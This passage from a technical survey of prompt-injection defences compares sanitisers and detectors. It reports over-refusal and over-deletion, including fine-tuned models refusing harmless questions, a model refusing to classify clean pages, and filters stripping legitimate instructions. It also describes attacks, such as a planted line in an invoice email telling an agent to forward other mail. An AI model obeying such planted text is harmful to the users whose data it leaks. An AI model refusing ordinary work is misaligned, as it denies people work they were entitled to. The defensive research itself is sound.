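Each example appears once without an injection, to teach the filter to return clean text unchanged, and three times with one, in three common attack styles. That makes about 76,000 cases. The script puts the injection at the start in 20% of the injected cases, at the end in another 20%, and at a random point in the rest. Nobody had to collect real attacks or label any text. The reported batch settings imply that the filter was trained on only about 9,600 cases.

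Early versions of the filter had two faults. One was that, after skipping an injection, they sometimes made up a continuation instead of copying the rest of the data. The base model had learned to continue text plausibly, and copying is similar enough to that task that the filter could revert to it. In the invoice email, such a filter could remove the planted instruction and then invent a due date. An invented date may be worse than a missing one, since the agent would report it as fact.

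Wang and colleagues corrected this with truncated cases. Before inserting the injection, the script cuts off the last third of the data in 10% of cases, cuts off the last half in another 10%, and removes all of it in 15%. The correct output then stops where the data stops, even mid-sentence, which trains the filter to accept abrupt endings.

The other fault was that the filter sometimes repeated its output endlessly because it failed to produce the token that ends a reply. That token also separates messages within the prompt. The solution was a new token used only to mark the end of the cleaned data.

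Tool outputs are often in JSON, where one missing bracket can make the whole output unreadable. DataFilter therefore runs on each field name and value separately, and a program then reassembles the JSON. DataFilter performs poorly when the user's request is very long, so a developer whose prompts include policies and tool descriptions has to extract the actual request first.

### Tagging each token

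*CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) treats sanitising as a labelling task, like marking the nouns and verbs in a sentence. A model labels each token by whether it is part of an instruction to an AI system, and the sanitiser deletes the tokens that are. The sanitiser isn't given the user's request and doesn't classify instructions as malicious or benign.

Whether an instruction is labelled depends on whom it is addressed to. In one training example, an email asks its recipient to post an application and make a payment, and also contains a planted note to the recipient's email assistant. Only the note is labelled. By the same standard, the payment request in the invoice email should stay, because it is addressed to the person paying.

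To get training data, Das and colleagues had GPT-4 mark the instructions to AI systems in 4,000 non-malicious samples from two public datasets, one on tool use and one on following instructions. A manual review of 100 samples per labelling run found errors in fewer than 5% on average. For a second version of the sanitiser, CommandSans*, they added 5,431 synthetic tool outputs containing attacks. They also inserted random characters and HTML tags during training to make this version less sensitive to small changes in the text.

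The labelling model is XLM-RoBERTa, an encoder with 279 million parameters. Das and colleagues chose a small encoder because it can't follow instructions, including injected ones. An injection can still cause it to assign the wrong labels.

The CommandSans paper also tests a comparable model trained to label only malicious injections. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, that model reduced the attack success rate from 35% to 22%, and CommandSans reduced it to 6%. This suggests that models learn to recognise instructions to an AI more easily than they learn to recognise attacks, although the two models were also trained on different texts.

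### Following an injection in order to find it

An injection may take up only a few dozen tokens in a 10,000-token document. PISanitizer, by Geng and colleagues, is designed for texts this long. Like known-answer detection, it uses a model's tendency to follow injections. It tells a separate model to do whatever the text says and has it generate a single token. It then measures the attention from that token to each token in the text. If the text contains an instruction that the model is about to follow, its words should receive the most attention.

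For each token k in the text, PISanitizer averages the attention over the H heads in each layer l and keeps the highest layer average:

s_k = max over l of [(1/H) · Σ_h a_k(l, h)]

Here a_k(l, h) is the attention from the generated token to token k in head h of layer l. The maximum matters because only some layers respond strongly to instructions. Suppose one token has invented layer averages of 0.01, 0.12 and 0.02, and another has invented averages of 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06. The mean is 0.05 for both tokens, but the maximum is 0.12 for the first and 0.06 for the second.

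An injection is usually a run of neighbouring tokens, so the next steps look for runs:

1. A smoothing filter evens out random variation in the scores from one token to the next.
2. The program finds the peaks and merges those that are close together, for example within 10 tokens.
3. It takes the group with the highest score and deletes it if that score exceeds a threshold.
4. It repeats the whole process until it finds nothing to delete, up to five times.

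Each round deletes at most one group, so a text with more than five separate injections would keep some of them. The defender must be able to read the attention weights of the separate model, which could be an open Llama model, but the agent itself can run on a closed model. Geng and colleagues report that sanitising a text with thousands of tokens takes about 1.8 seconds.

They argue that attackers face a trade-off, since an injection that compels a model more strongly also draws more attention and is easier to find. The same reasoning applies to harmless instructions. PISanitizer doesn't use the user's request, and its authors assume that the data normally contains no instructions. In a clean invoice email, the payment request might be the strongest instruction present, and only the threshold would keep it from being removed.

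### Comparing sentences with the request

SONAR, by Datta and colleagues, removes whole sentences. It uses a natural language inference model, which estimates the probability that one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The model needs no extra training, and it can't carry out an injection because it outputs only probabilities.

For each sentence S_i and the user's request I, SONAR computes:

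a_i = p_e(I, S_i) − p_c(I, S_i)

c_i = p_c(S_i, I)

q_i = z(c_i) + z(−a_i)

Here p_e is the probability that the first text implies the second, and p_c is the probability that it contradicts it. The function z converts a value into its distance from the average for that text, in standard deviations. A high q_i means the sentence conflicts with the request more than the other sentences do. In a technical manual where most sentences have a contradiction score of about 0.02, a sentence with 0.20 stands out, although it would not be flagged at a fixed threshold of 0.5.

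SONAR then builds up the set of sentences to delete:

1. It marks as a "seed" any sentence whose q_i is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average. If there is none, it marks the sentence with the highest q_i.
2. It also marks any sentence that the inference model rates as likely to be a command, whatever the user's request.
3. It extends the marked area to neighbouring sentences that fit the request poorly, and deletes everything from the first marked sentence to the last.
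4. It deletes nearby sentences that are closely linked in meaning to a seed, such as filler around an injection that doesn't conflict with the request by itself.

If this would delete the entire text, SONAR keeps the least suspicious sentence.

The statistics work badly for short texts. Among n values, none can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from the average. For an email of three sentences the limit is 1.41, so no sentence can reach the threshold of 1.5, and SONAR always falls back on the sentence with the highest score. The clean invoice email has two sentences, the due date and the payment request. SONAR always deletes at least one sentence from such a text and keeps at least one, so it would delete one of the two, probably the payment request, which reads like a command. Datta and colleagues accept the loss of one sentence from a clean text because it makes little difference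 in a longer one.

### Two principles of removal

Some sanitisers remove every instruction to an AI system, on the view that data shouldn't contain any. CommandSans does this most directly. Others, such as the Tool-Output Firewall and DataFilter, are meant to remove only what doesn't serve the user's task. SONAR combines the two approaches by comparing sentences with the user's request and also marking anything that reads like a command.

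The table applies both principles to the invoice email. It includes one more sentence, a harmless note from the supplier that asks any AI assistant paying the invoice to put the invoice number in the reference field.

| Sentence | Remove every instruction to an AI | Remove what doesn't serve the task: user wants the due date | Remove what doesn't serve the task: user wants the invoice paid |
|---|---|---|---|
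| Due date | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Request that the person paying quote the invoice number | Keep | Either | Keep |
| Supplier's note to AI assistants | Remove | Either | Keep |
| Planted instruction to forward other emails | Remove | Remove | Remove |

Both principles handle the planted instruction correctly, but they differ on the supplier's note. A sanitiser that removes every instruction to an AI will delete the note even when the agent needs it. Such notes are rare in ordinary email, but they may become more common as more people expect agents to read what they write.

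Under the first principle, the sanitiser keeps the payment request only if it can identify whom a sentence addresses. CommandSans was trained on labels that make this distinction, but PISanitizer and SONAR's test for commands don't make it. The distinction is also not always clear, because an agent paying a bill for someone has to act on instructions that the sender wrote for that person.

A sanitiser that removes every instruction to an AI doesn't have to work out what the user wants. Its output also doesn't depend on the user, so an operator could clean a shared document once and reuse it for every request.

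A sanitiser that sees the user's request can keep more of the data. When Wang and colleagues trained a version of DataFilter without the request, it stopped every attack in their AgentDojo tests by discarding anything that looked like an instruction, including many harmless sentences. This suggests that DataFilter relies on the request to decide which instructions to keep. The result is not quite a test of the CommandSans approach, because this version of DataFilter had no labels to teach it the difference between instructions to people and instructions to AI systems.

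The user's request helps more when it is specific. A question about a due date rules out almost every action, but if the user asks the agent to deal with all the overnight emails, nearly any instruction in the mailbox could be part of the task.

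## How often do detectors flag harmless text, and what does that cost?

Suppose an agent reads 10,000 emails and web pages, and one of them contains an injection. A detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate will probably catch it. The detector will also flag about 100 of the 9,999 clean texts, so fewer than 1% of the texts it flags will contain an injection.

### What a small error rate adds up to

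Precision is the share of flags that are real attacks. If r is the recall, f is the FPR and π is the share of texts that contain an injection, then:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

In the example, a flag raises the probability of an injection from 0.01% to 0.94%, which is the detector's precision. If a person needs two minutes to check each flag, finding one injection takes about three and a half hours. For half of the flags to be real, the FPR would have to be about 0.01%.

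Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are. *PIDS-Bench*, a detector benchmark by Shire and Kim (2026), reports the calculated precision of a DeBERTa classifier they trained: 89% with one attack in ten texts, 43% with one in a hundred and 7% with one in a thousand.

A deployed system seems to have had the same problem. To find candidate pages for BrowseSafe++, Chen and colleagues used a browser agent's classifier, which had flagged about 603,000 pages. Adding pages found by text patterns and removing duplicates gave 1,092,957 candidates. By a three-model vote, 58,036 of these, or 5.3%, contained an injection. Even if all of those had come from the classifier, only about one in ten of its flags would have been correct. The vote can also be wrong, and the operator may have set a low threshold for flagging pages.

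An agent also reads many texts in a single task. If each clean text has a probability f of a false flag, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false flag in n texts is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A detector with a false positive rate of 1% per tool call interrupts about 18% of clean tasks that make 20 calls, and one with a rate of 5% interrupts about 64%. To interrupt no more than 1% of these tasks, a detector would need a rate of about 0.05%.

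In practice, false positives aren't independent. A classifier gives the same score to the same text every time, so an agent that reads 20 invoices made from one template may get no flags or 20. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the share of 20-call tasks interrupted could range from 1%, if every call in an affected task is flagged, to 20%, if no task has more than one flag.

When false positives cluster in certain kinds of text, they interrupt fewer tasks overall, but the interruptions fall mostly on the users who work with that text. Shire and Kim's classifier flagged 37% of harmless security-related prompts from one public collection and 5% of those from another. Suppose the FPR is 0.1% on the text that nine users in ten work with and 9.1% on the text that the tenth works with. The average is still 1%. If each task takes 20 calls, the detector interrupts 2% of tasks for most users and 85%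 for the tenth, or about 10% overall.

### Words that are common in attacks

Li and Liu built a test set called NotInject to measure how often trigger words make detectors flag harmless text. To find these words, they compared word frequencies in attacks and in harmless text, and picked those that ranked much higher in attacks. GPT-4o mini and three people with security expertise then removed words that had no real connection to attacks. GPT-4o mini used the remaining words to write 339 harmless texts, each containing one, two or three of them, and the researchers checked the texts by hand.

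The table shows their results. Deepset and Fmops are open classifiers, Lakera Guard is a commercial service, and Llama Guard 3 is Meta's general safety filter.

| Detector | NotInject texts flagged | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 94.4% | 65.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
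| GPT-4o as judge | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| PIGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |

The first three detectors caught over 90% of attacks, but they also flagged most ordinary prompts. Llama Guard 3 flagged almost nothing in NotInject, but it missed most attacks. PIGuard, which its developers trained to ignore trigger words, flagged slightly fewer NotInject texts than ordinary ones, so its remaining false positives must have causes other than trigger words.

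In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) removed the trigger words from the 113 NotInject texts that contain three of them. The share of texts flagged fell from 53.9% to 23.8% for ProtectAI v2, from 11.5% to 1.7% for Prompt Guard 2, and only from 87.6% to 86.7% for deepset. Trigger words therefore explain more than half of ProtectAI v2's and Prompt Guard 2's false positives on these texts, but almost none of deepset's.

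The two studies' results for Lakera Guard are inconsistent. Li and colleagues report that it flagged 58.5% of the texts with three trigger words. Li and Liu found that it flagged 42 texts, or 12.4% of the whole set. Even if all 42 had three trigger words, that would be only 37% of the 113 texts in that group. Either the service changed between the two tests or the researchers configured it differently.

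Some newer safety filters do well on NotInject. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma flagged none of the texts. IBM's Granite filter did worst, flagging 1.8% of the texts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. These are general safety filters, and flagging few NotInject texts doesn't mean a filter catches injections, as Llama Guard 3 shows.

The test is also too small to show that a detector is good enough for an agent. If a detector flags none of 339 clean texts, its true FPR could still be as high as 0.9% (at 95% confidence), which would interrupt about 16% of 20-call tasks. To show that the FPR is no higher than 0.05%, a test would need about 6,000 clean texts with no false flags. NotInject also consists of prompts, not emails or web pages, and Li and Liu warn that it may understate over-defence in fields such as healthcare and finance.

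### Harmless instructions, position and topic

Emails and documents often contain instructions to people. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, built a dataset of 5,441 synthetic prompts, many of which include such instructions. Most of the prompts imitate an application, with a task such as summarising followed by a quoted document and an inserted instruction. Harmless and malicious instructions each appear both inside the document and after it, so a classifier that used only the instruction's position would label just 54% of these prompts correctly.

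The classifier deepset released in 2023 flagged 332 of the 418 clean prompts in the test set. It flagged all 322 that combined a quoted document with a harmless instruction, but only 10 of the other 96, most of which were plain factual questions. The classifier seems to treat the normal structure of an application's prompt as a sign of attack. ProtectAI v2 flagged only about 11 of the same prompts.

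Akhi's own classifier flagged none of the prompts with a harmless instruction after the document. It flagged 21.5% of those with a harmless instruction inside the document that was addressed to a person, such as a request to correct a due date. The payment request in the invoice email is an instruction of this kind. The difference may not be due to position, because the instructions after the document also served a different purpose, which was to tell the AI how to do its task.

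The clearest evidence of position bias comes from fine-tuned models, not detectors. Li and colleagues tested StruQ and SecAlign, two methods that train the agent's own model to resist injections. They put two harmless exam questions in one prompt and recorded how often the model refused each. On questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, the original Llama 3 refused 0.5% of the first questions and 4% of the second. After training with StruQ, it refused 6% of the first and 90% of the second. Li and colleagues attribute this to attacks tending to come late in the training prompts, which teaches the model to refuse whatever comes last. A detector trained on similar data could learn the same bias, but Li and colleagues did not test detectors for it.

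Their evidence on the effect of topic also comes from fine-tuned models. Llama 3's average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 31.6% to 12.8% after StruQ training. They attribute the drop to subjects missing from the training data, but they did not compare familiar subjects with unfamiliar ones, so the training may have damaged the model's reasoning in general.

Shire and Kim provide better evidence on how a text's topic affects false positives. They trained a classifier based on DistilBERT, a small encoder, and tested it on 250 clean texts from each of four fields. It flagged 25% of the legal texts, 3% of the computer code, 1% of the financial texts and 0.2% of the medical texts. The legal figure varied widely between training runs, but a much simpler classifier based on word frequencies also flagged 25% of the legal texts and none of the medical ones. Testing either detector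 only on medical text would not show how often it flags legal text.

### Fixes that work on one test set

Shire and Kim's main test of over-defence uses two sets of harmless prompts about subjects such as computer security and system prompts. For the first set, they selected 872 prompts from three public collections by subject, not by whether a detector had flagged them. The second set has 600 prompts written to resemble attacks. Two people checked a sample of 200 and agreed in 199 cases on whether the text was harmless.

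Their DeBERTa classifier flagged 1.2% of ordinary clean texts, but 31.4% of the public prompts and 48.1% of the written ones. To correct this, they added 419 harmless prompts in the style of the written set to the training data and retrained the classifier.

| Harmless prompts flagged | Before the extra training data | After |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, written prompts | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| DeBERTa, public prompts | 31.4% | 31.0% |
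| DistilBERT, written prompts | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| DistilBERT, public prompts | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The extra data barely improved the DeBERTa classifier on the public prompts, so a developer who tested only on the written prompts would wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem. Shire and Kim tried between 100 and 419 extra prompts and found no clear benefit from using more. They did not try adding harmless prompts from public collections, which might work better.

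Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem either. They looked for thresholds that kept the F1 score at 0.95 or above. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It is high only when both are high. Within that limit, the DeBERTa classifier's lowest false positive rate on the public prompts was 22.6%, averaged over five training runs. In one run, the classifier gave 32% of harmless prompts an injection probability of 0.9 or more, so a threshold high enough to pass them would also miss many attacks.

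The classifier flagged 59% of the public prompts that contained an explicit instruction, such as asking the model to play a role, and 25% of the others. Vocabulary probably also affects what gets flagged, since a simple set of keyword rules caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the main test but flagged 23% of the harmless security-related prompts.

Adding attacks to the training data can make over-defence worse. Akhi added 24 examples of disguised attacks, most of them in encoded text. The classifier then caught 96% of encoded attacks, up from 23%, even with encodings it had not seen in training. But it also flagged 91% of harmless encoded texts, up from 8%, because the training data had no harmless encoded text. These figures come from 50 attacks and 50 harmless texts.

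Li and Liu saw a smaller effect when they added attacks in scarce formats such as CSV to the training data. Their classifier went from flagging 25% of NotInject texts to flagging 36%, and the rate fell to 13% only after they retrained it with harmless texts built around its trigger tokens. Both results suggest that each new kind of attack in the training data needs harmless examples in the same form. The matched pages used to train BrowseSafe-Guard include such examples.

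### Web pages

The BrowseSafe++ test set contains 9,175 of the matched web-page pairs. Chen and colleagues tested each detector on every page as HTML, as Markdown and as an accessibility tree, the structured description that browsers provide for screen readers. Depending on the format, GPT-6 Astra flagged 13.8% to 15.1% of the clean pages, Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 3.8% to 4.8%, and BrowseSafe-Guard flagged 1.35% to 7.40%.

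The table gives the HTML results. Recall is calculated from the reported accuracy and FPR. The last two columns are calculated with the formulas from the start of the section, assuming one injected page in 10,000 and independent errors.

| Detector | F1 | FPR | Recall | Real attacks among flags | 20-page clean tasks interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.3% | 1.35% | 98% | 0.72% | 24% |
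| GPT-6 Astra | 91.6% | 14.3% | 97% | 0.07% | 95% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 21.0% | 98% | 0.05% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.5% | 4.0% | 80% | 0.20% | 56% |

GPT-6 Astra has a higher F1 than Claude Opus 5.5 because it misses fewer attacks and half of the test pages contain an injection. With that split, a detector has as many chances to miss an attack as to flag a harmless page. If only one page in 10,000 contained an injection, false flags would matter far more than missed attacks. Astra's F1 would then be about 0.13% and Opus's about 0.40%, reversing their order. An F1 score from a balanced test set is therefore a poor basis for choosing a detector for ordinary web pages.

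Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify some clean HTML pages and flagged 6.5% of the rest. Its false-positive rate rises to 23.6% if refusals count as flags. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, flagged 67% of clean HTML pages.

These rates may not apply to ordinary browsing. A language model rewrote the pages to remove private information, and most of the clean pages come from sites that had carried a real injection. Sites that attract attackers, such as forums, may contain more suspicious-looking text than most. On the other hand, Chen and colleagues discarded any pair whose clean copy failed a check for injections, which may have removed some of the hardest cases. They used Claude Sonnet 5 in that check, yet the same model, used as a detector, flagged 21% to 28% of the remaining clean pages.

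BrowseSafe-Guard also has an advantage over the general models because its training pages came from the same collection as the test pages and were rewritten in the same way. Its results show what a small detector can do on pages like those it was trained on, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would perform on a company's internal wiki or a mailbox.

### Text from a source the detector has not seen

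Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much detectors depend on familiar sources. The study combined 18 public datasets, about 105,000 texts in total, covering injections, other attacks on language models and harmless text. The detectors were linear classifiers that used a language model's internal activations as input. Fomin first trained and tested them on different texts from the same datasets, as is usual. Fomin then trained the classifier on all the datasets except one and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. The paper calls this second test leave-one-dataset-out.

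The usual test gave an AUC of 0.996 with Llama 3.1 8B. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen clean text. The AUC fell to 0.912 when each dataset was left out in turn. For three other models, it fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

One of the datasets consists of harmless emails from the energy company Enron. The classifier flagged 0.8% of the test emails when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it included none. The two figures come from different samples of emails, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. If the errors were independent, false positives would interrupt 15% of tasks involving 20 emails at the first rate and 98% at the second.

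The classifier could often label a text correctly in the usual test by recognising its source, because six datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text. A separate classifier could identify the source from the same activations 89% of the time. Fomin tried seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on their training sources, and none closed the gap.

A new format can also raise the false-positive rate. Tool outputs often arrive as JSON, so Shire and Kim put harmless security-related prompts into JSON fields. Their DeBERTa classifier flagged 72% of them, compared with 38% of the full set of such prompts in their original form.

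For general models used as judges, the wording of the prompt matters more than the source of the training data. Fomin tried four prompts with Llama 3.1 8B. One caught 11% of indirect injections at an FPR of 1.4%. Another, which told the model to act as a security analyst, caught 93% at an average FPR of 18.9%. That prompt flagged 91% of the harmless emails from BIPIA, a benchmark for indirect injection, and an operator of an email agent could not tell this from the average.

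The next table compares how three off-the-shelf classifiers performed on harmless text in different studies. Fomin describes the deepset model as version 2, so it may not be the one the other studies tested.

| Harmless texts | ProtectAI v2 | Deepset | Prompt Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-style and other prompts (Akhi) | 2.6% | 79.4% | Not tested |
| Mixed public datasets (Fomin) | 4.2% | 82.4% | 0.4% |
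| Public security-related prompts (Shire and Kim) | 8.3% | 82.5% | 10.2% |
| Ordinary prompts (Li and colleagues) | 13.8% | 65.9% | 7.4% |
| Written security-related prompts (Shire and Kim) | 41.0% | 77.3% | 22.3% |
| Prompts with three trigger words (Li and colleagues) | 53.9% | 87.6% | 11.5% |

Deepset's classifier flags too much harmless text to be usable in any of these settings. The FPRs of the other two vary so much that an operator has to measure them on the emails, pages and files the agent will read. ProtectAI v2 ranges from 2.6% to 53.9%, and Prompt Guard 2 from 0.4% to 22.3%. Their lower rates also come with low recall. ProtectAI v2 caught 8% of Fomin's indirect injections, and Prompt Guard 2 caught 37%.

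### Injections that the agent would have ignored

A correct flag can also leave the user worse off. If the invoice email contains an injection that the agent would have ignored, withholding the email prevents no theft and keeps the user from getting the due date. The usual FPR doesn't include this loss because the email does contain an injection.

Such cases may be common. When Chen and colleagues replayed unmodified injections from their dataset against seven agents, the attacks succeeded on only 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks. At a 4.0% success rate, the detector from the start of this section would produce about 2,600 false flags for every successful attack it prevented. The ratio would be much lower against attackers who revise their text until it works.

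Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, defined and measured FPR-S, the share of injected texts that the defence rejects even though the model would have completed the original task. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B had to classify the sentiment of 500 texts that contained injections. They repeated it with six versions of the developer's instructions, which varied in how much they protected the model.

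With the two most protective versions of the instructions, the model resisted all 500 injections. With the others, it resisted between 235 and 457. The existing detectors tested rejected 86% to 100% of the texts that the model would have handled correctly. With the most protective instructions, those detectors prevented no attacks, because none would have succeeded, and they blocked at least 90% of the tasks.

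Their own defence, BASIS, tries to predict whether the model will follow an injection. It reads the model's attention as the model processes the prompt, before it writes an answer. For each attention head, it calculates:

ρ = S_ins / (S_ins + S_data)

S_ins is the attention on the developer's instructions, and S_data is the attention on the untrusted text. A value near 1 means the head attends mostly to the instructions, and a value near 0 means it attends mostly to the data. One small classifier uses these values to estimate whether an injection is present, and another estimates whether the model will follow it. BASIS rejects the text only if both estimates exceed their thresholds.

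BASIS reduced FPR-S to between 0% and 12.4%, with a residual attack success of at most 3.8%. With the hardest version of the instructions, the model resisted only 235 of the 500 injections. Prompt Guard rejected all 500 texts and let no attacks through. BASIS rejected about 21 of the 235 texts that the model would have handled correctly, which saved 214 tasks, but it let 19 successful attacks through.

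Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the model can do, because a wrong sentiment label does little harm, while 19 forwarded mailboxes would be a serious breach. BASIS also requires access to the model's attention weights, and its second classifier needs examples of attacks that succeeded and attacks that failed against that model. MELON, which stops the agent only when it is about to act on an injection, gets some of the same benefit without access to the attention weights.

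## What do sanitisers damage, and what do they leave behind?

A detector that wrongly flags an email keeps the whole email from the agent. A sanitiser may wrongly remove only a sentence or a few words, which is usually less serious but harder to notice. Sanitisers can also miss planted text, especially if it doesn't read like an instruction.

### Harmless text that sanitisers delete

The to-do email in AgentDojo is a list of imperatives, and a user who asks what is due this week needs all of them. Wang and colleagues designed DataFilter to keep such items if they fit the user's request. But the fixed prompt used with every text lists requests, imperative sentences and questions among the things to remove, so a colleague's question in an email could also be removed.

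With no attack, GPT-4o completed 79 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks without a defence, 77 with DataFilter, and 70 with Wang and colleagues' own version of PromptArmor, which sometimes removed harmless content. DataFilter's two-task drop could be chance, because GPT-4o's answers vary between runs.

DataFilter does much worse on long documents. Its developers fixed several faults in early versions, including invented continuations, endless repetition and broken JSON, and they advise against giving it long user prompts. Geng and colleagues tested DataFilter, their own PISanitizer and an earlier sanitiser called PromptLocate on clean inputs of roughly 4,000 to 20,000 tokens. Each task in the table has its own scoring method, and the best possible score is 1.

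| Task on clean documents | No defence | DataFilter | PromptLocate | PISanitizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the paragraph that matches a summary | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Answer questions from several documents | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Write the next line of a program | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Summarise a government report | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Summarise several news articles | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

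DataFilter hardly affected the summaries, but the paragraph search failed most of the time. Removing a passage can leave a summary usable, but it makes a search fail if that passage is the one it needs. A developer who tested DataFilter only on summaries would miss most of the damage.

PromptLocate uses the detector DataSentinel to decide whether a text needs cleaning. DataSentinel flagged every clean document in these tests, so its false positives probably led to PromptLocate's false deletions.

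PISanitizer removed an average of 0.81 tokens per clean document. But those documents were research papers, reports and news articles, which contain few instructions, so this result doesn't show how it would treat a to-do list. When the documents contained injections, about a fifth of the tokens it removed were harmless, and it left about a tenth of the injected tokens in place.

SONAR deletes at least one sentence from any text that has two or more. Datta and colleagues tested it on clean texts with five models and found that task fidelity fell by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points. That seems a small loss, given that the texts averaged only 2.2 sentences. It may be small because task fidelity measures whether an answer addresses the user's task and, by design, not whether its facts are correct, so a model that summarised half an email could still get full marks.

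### A filter that deletes every instruction

The version of DataFilter trained without the user's request discarded everything that looked like an instruction and had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% on AgentDojo. Wang and colleagues say this reduced utility but give no figure. The finished filter, which sees the request, had an ASR of at most 1.2% across four styles of attack.

A sanitiser that deletes every instruction removes nearly every injection, along with a lot of harmless instructions. This is like setting a detector's threshold so low that it flags almost anything suspicious.

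The filter probably learned this behaviour because its training data contained few harmless instructions alongside the injected ones. Without the request, it had little basis for distinguishing a to-do list item from a planted command.

A simplified version of PISanitizer shows the same trade-off with an explicit threshold. Geng and colleagues deleted every token whose attention score exceeded a fixed value. At a threshold of 0.01, the ASR was 2% and the score on clean multi-document questions was 0.54. At 0.05, the clean score matched the undefended score of 0.59, but the ASR rose to 16%. The full method, which considers neighbouring tokens together, had an ASR of 1% and a clean score of 0.59.

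Giving a sanitiser the user's request doesn't always help. When Geng and colleagues had PISanitizer's model answer the user's question instead of following any instructions in the text, the clean score fell from 0.59 to 0.42. The model attended to the words that answered the question, so PISanitizer deleted them.

A sanitiser's prompt can also set the balance between removing attacks and keeping harmless text. Lin and colleagues instruct their sanitiser for tool descriptions to delete anything it isn't sure is factual, and to remove a whole sentence if any part of it breaks a rule. The rules prohibit if–then statements and numbered steps, which are also common in legitimate documentation, so a description could lose its explanation of when to use the tool.

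### Does token-level removal need calibration?

Das and colleagues say that CommandSans "does not require calibration" because it removes every instruction to an AI without judging which ones are malicious. An operator has no threshold to set, but the model still needs a cut-off for classifying each token as part of such an instruction or not.

The paper doesn't state one. It does report AUC figures, which require a score for each token, so the cut-off is presumably the usual 0.5. The training also affects what that 0.5 means. Because most tokens don't belong to instructions, Das and colleagues weighted each class by the inverse of its frequency. Let s be the share of training tokens that belong to instructions, p the true probability that a given token does, and q the model's score. The expected loss for that token is then proportional to:

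−(p / s) · ln q − ((1 − p) / (1 − s)) · ln(1 − q)

This is lowest when:

q / (1 − q) = (p / s) / ((1 − p) / (1 − s))

The score q is therefore above 0.5 exactly when p is above s. If 10% of the training tokens belonged to instructions, an ideally trained model would delete any token with more than a 10% chance of belonging to one, whereas without the weights the cutoff would be 50%. The training data and the weights in effect set a threshold that the operator never sees.

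While tuning CommandSans, the developers compared 14 combinations of base model and training data, which found between 25% and 95% of the instruction tokens in AgentDojo's tool outputs. They tracked performance during development on text from AgentDojo and a second benchmark, and later reported results on both. One of the two examples in their labelling prompt is a to-do list containing AgentDojo's standard attack. The AgentDojo results are therefore weak evidence that CommandSans would work on an unfamiliar mailbox without adjustment.

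The paper doesn't report how often CommandSans* deletes harmless tokens, but its other figures allow an estimate. On the AgentDojo text, 95.8% of the tokens that CommandSans* marked as instructions were instructions, it found 90.5% of all instruction tokens, and its overall accuracy was 96.0%. These figures imply that it would delete about 1.7% of harmless tokens. The correct labels came from GPT-4, so some of these errors may be disagreements about what counts as an instruction.

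SEP, a test by Zverev and colleagues, measures how well models separate instructions from data. On SEP, the sanitised text matched the clean original exactly in 82% of cases with CommandSans and 95% with the model trained to find only malicious text. The comparison probably used texts without injections, because the second model barely reduced the ASR. It must have left most injections in place, so its output could not have matched the originals 95% of the time if the inputs had contained them. If so, CommandSans altered 18% of the clean texts.

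The effect on completed tasks varied by model. These numbers, calculated from the reported percentages, are how many of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks each model completed when there was no attack.

| Agent model | No defence | CommandSans | CommandSans* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67 | 72 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 86 | 82 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77 | 66 | 72 |

Das and colleagues report no significant loss of utility. The gains with GPT-4o suggest that some of these differences are due to chance, but the drop of 11 tasks with Gemini is large enough that an operator should check for it. The claim holds only in that the developers have already chosen the setting. An operator still needs to measure false deletions on their own texts and, if there are too many, change the hidden cut-off or retrain the model.

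Datta and colleagues make a similar claim for SONAR, which gave identical results on one benchmark across a wide range of thresholds. They attribute this to a clear gap between the scores of harmless and injected sentences. The short texts may be part of the reason. With the simplest attack, texts averaged 3.2 sentences, and in a three-sentence text SONAR falls back on deleting the highest-scoring sentence, so raising the threshold changes nothing.

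### Planted text that reads like a fact

Most sanitisers look for instructions, so they can miss planted text that only makes a claim. *CausalArmor* (2026), another defence for agents, sanitises text by prompting a model to remove instructions and keep only factual data relevant to the user's request. A false due date in an invoice email would meet those criteria. Rules can catch some claims, but someone has to anticipate each kind. Lim and colleagues, for example, remove any statement that a payee's account has changed.

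Other planted text gives an instruction in a less obvious form. One of 360 attempts by expert testers got past CommandSans, using a request presented as compliance rules. Wang and colleagues found that some injections that got past DataFilter looked like a necessary step in the user's task. Removing the instruction may not be enough. In a test with questions about code, CommandSans deleted the planted instructions but left the malicious code that came with them, and the ASR fell only from 35.5% to 35.0%.

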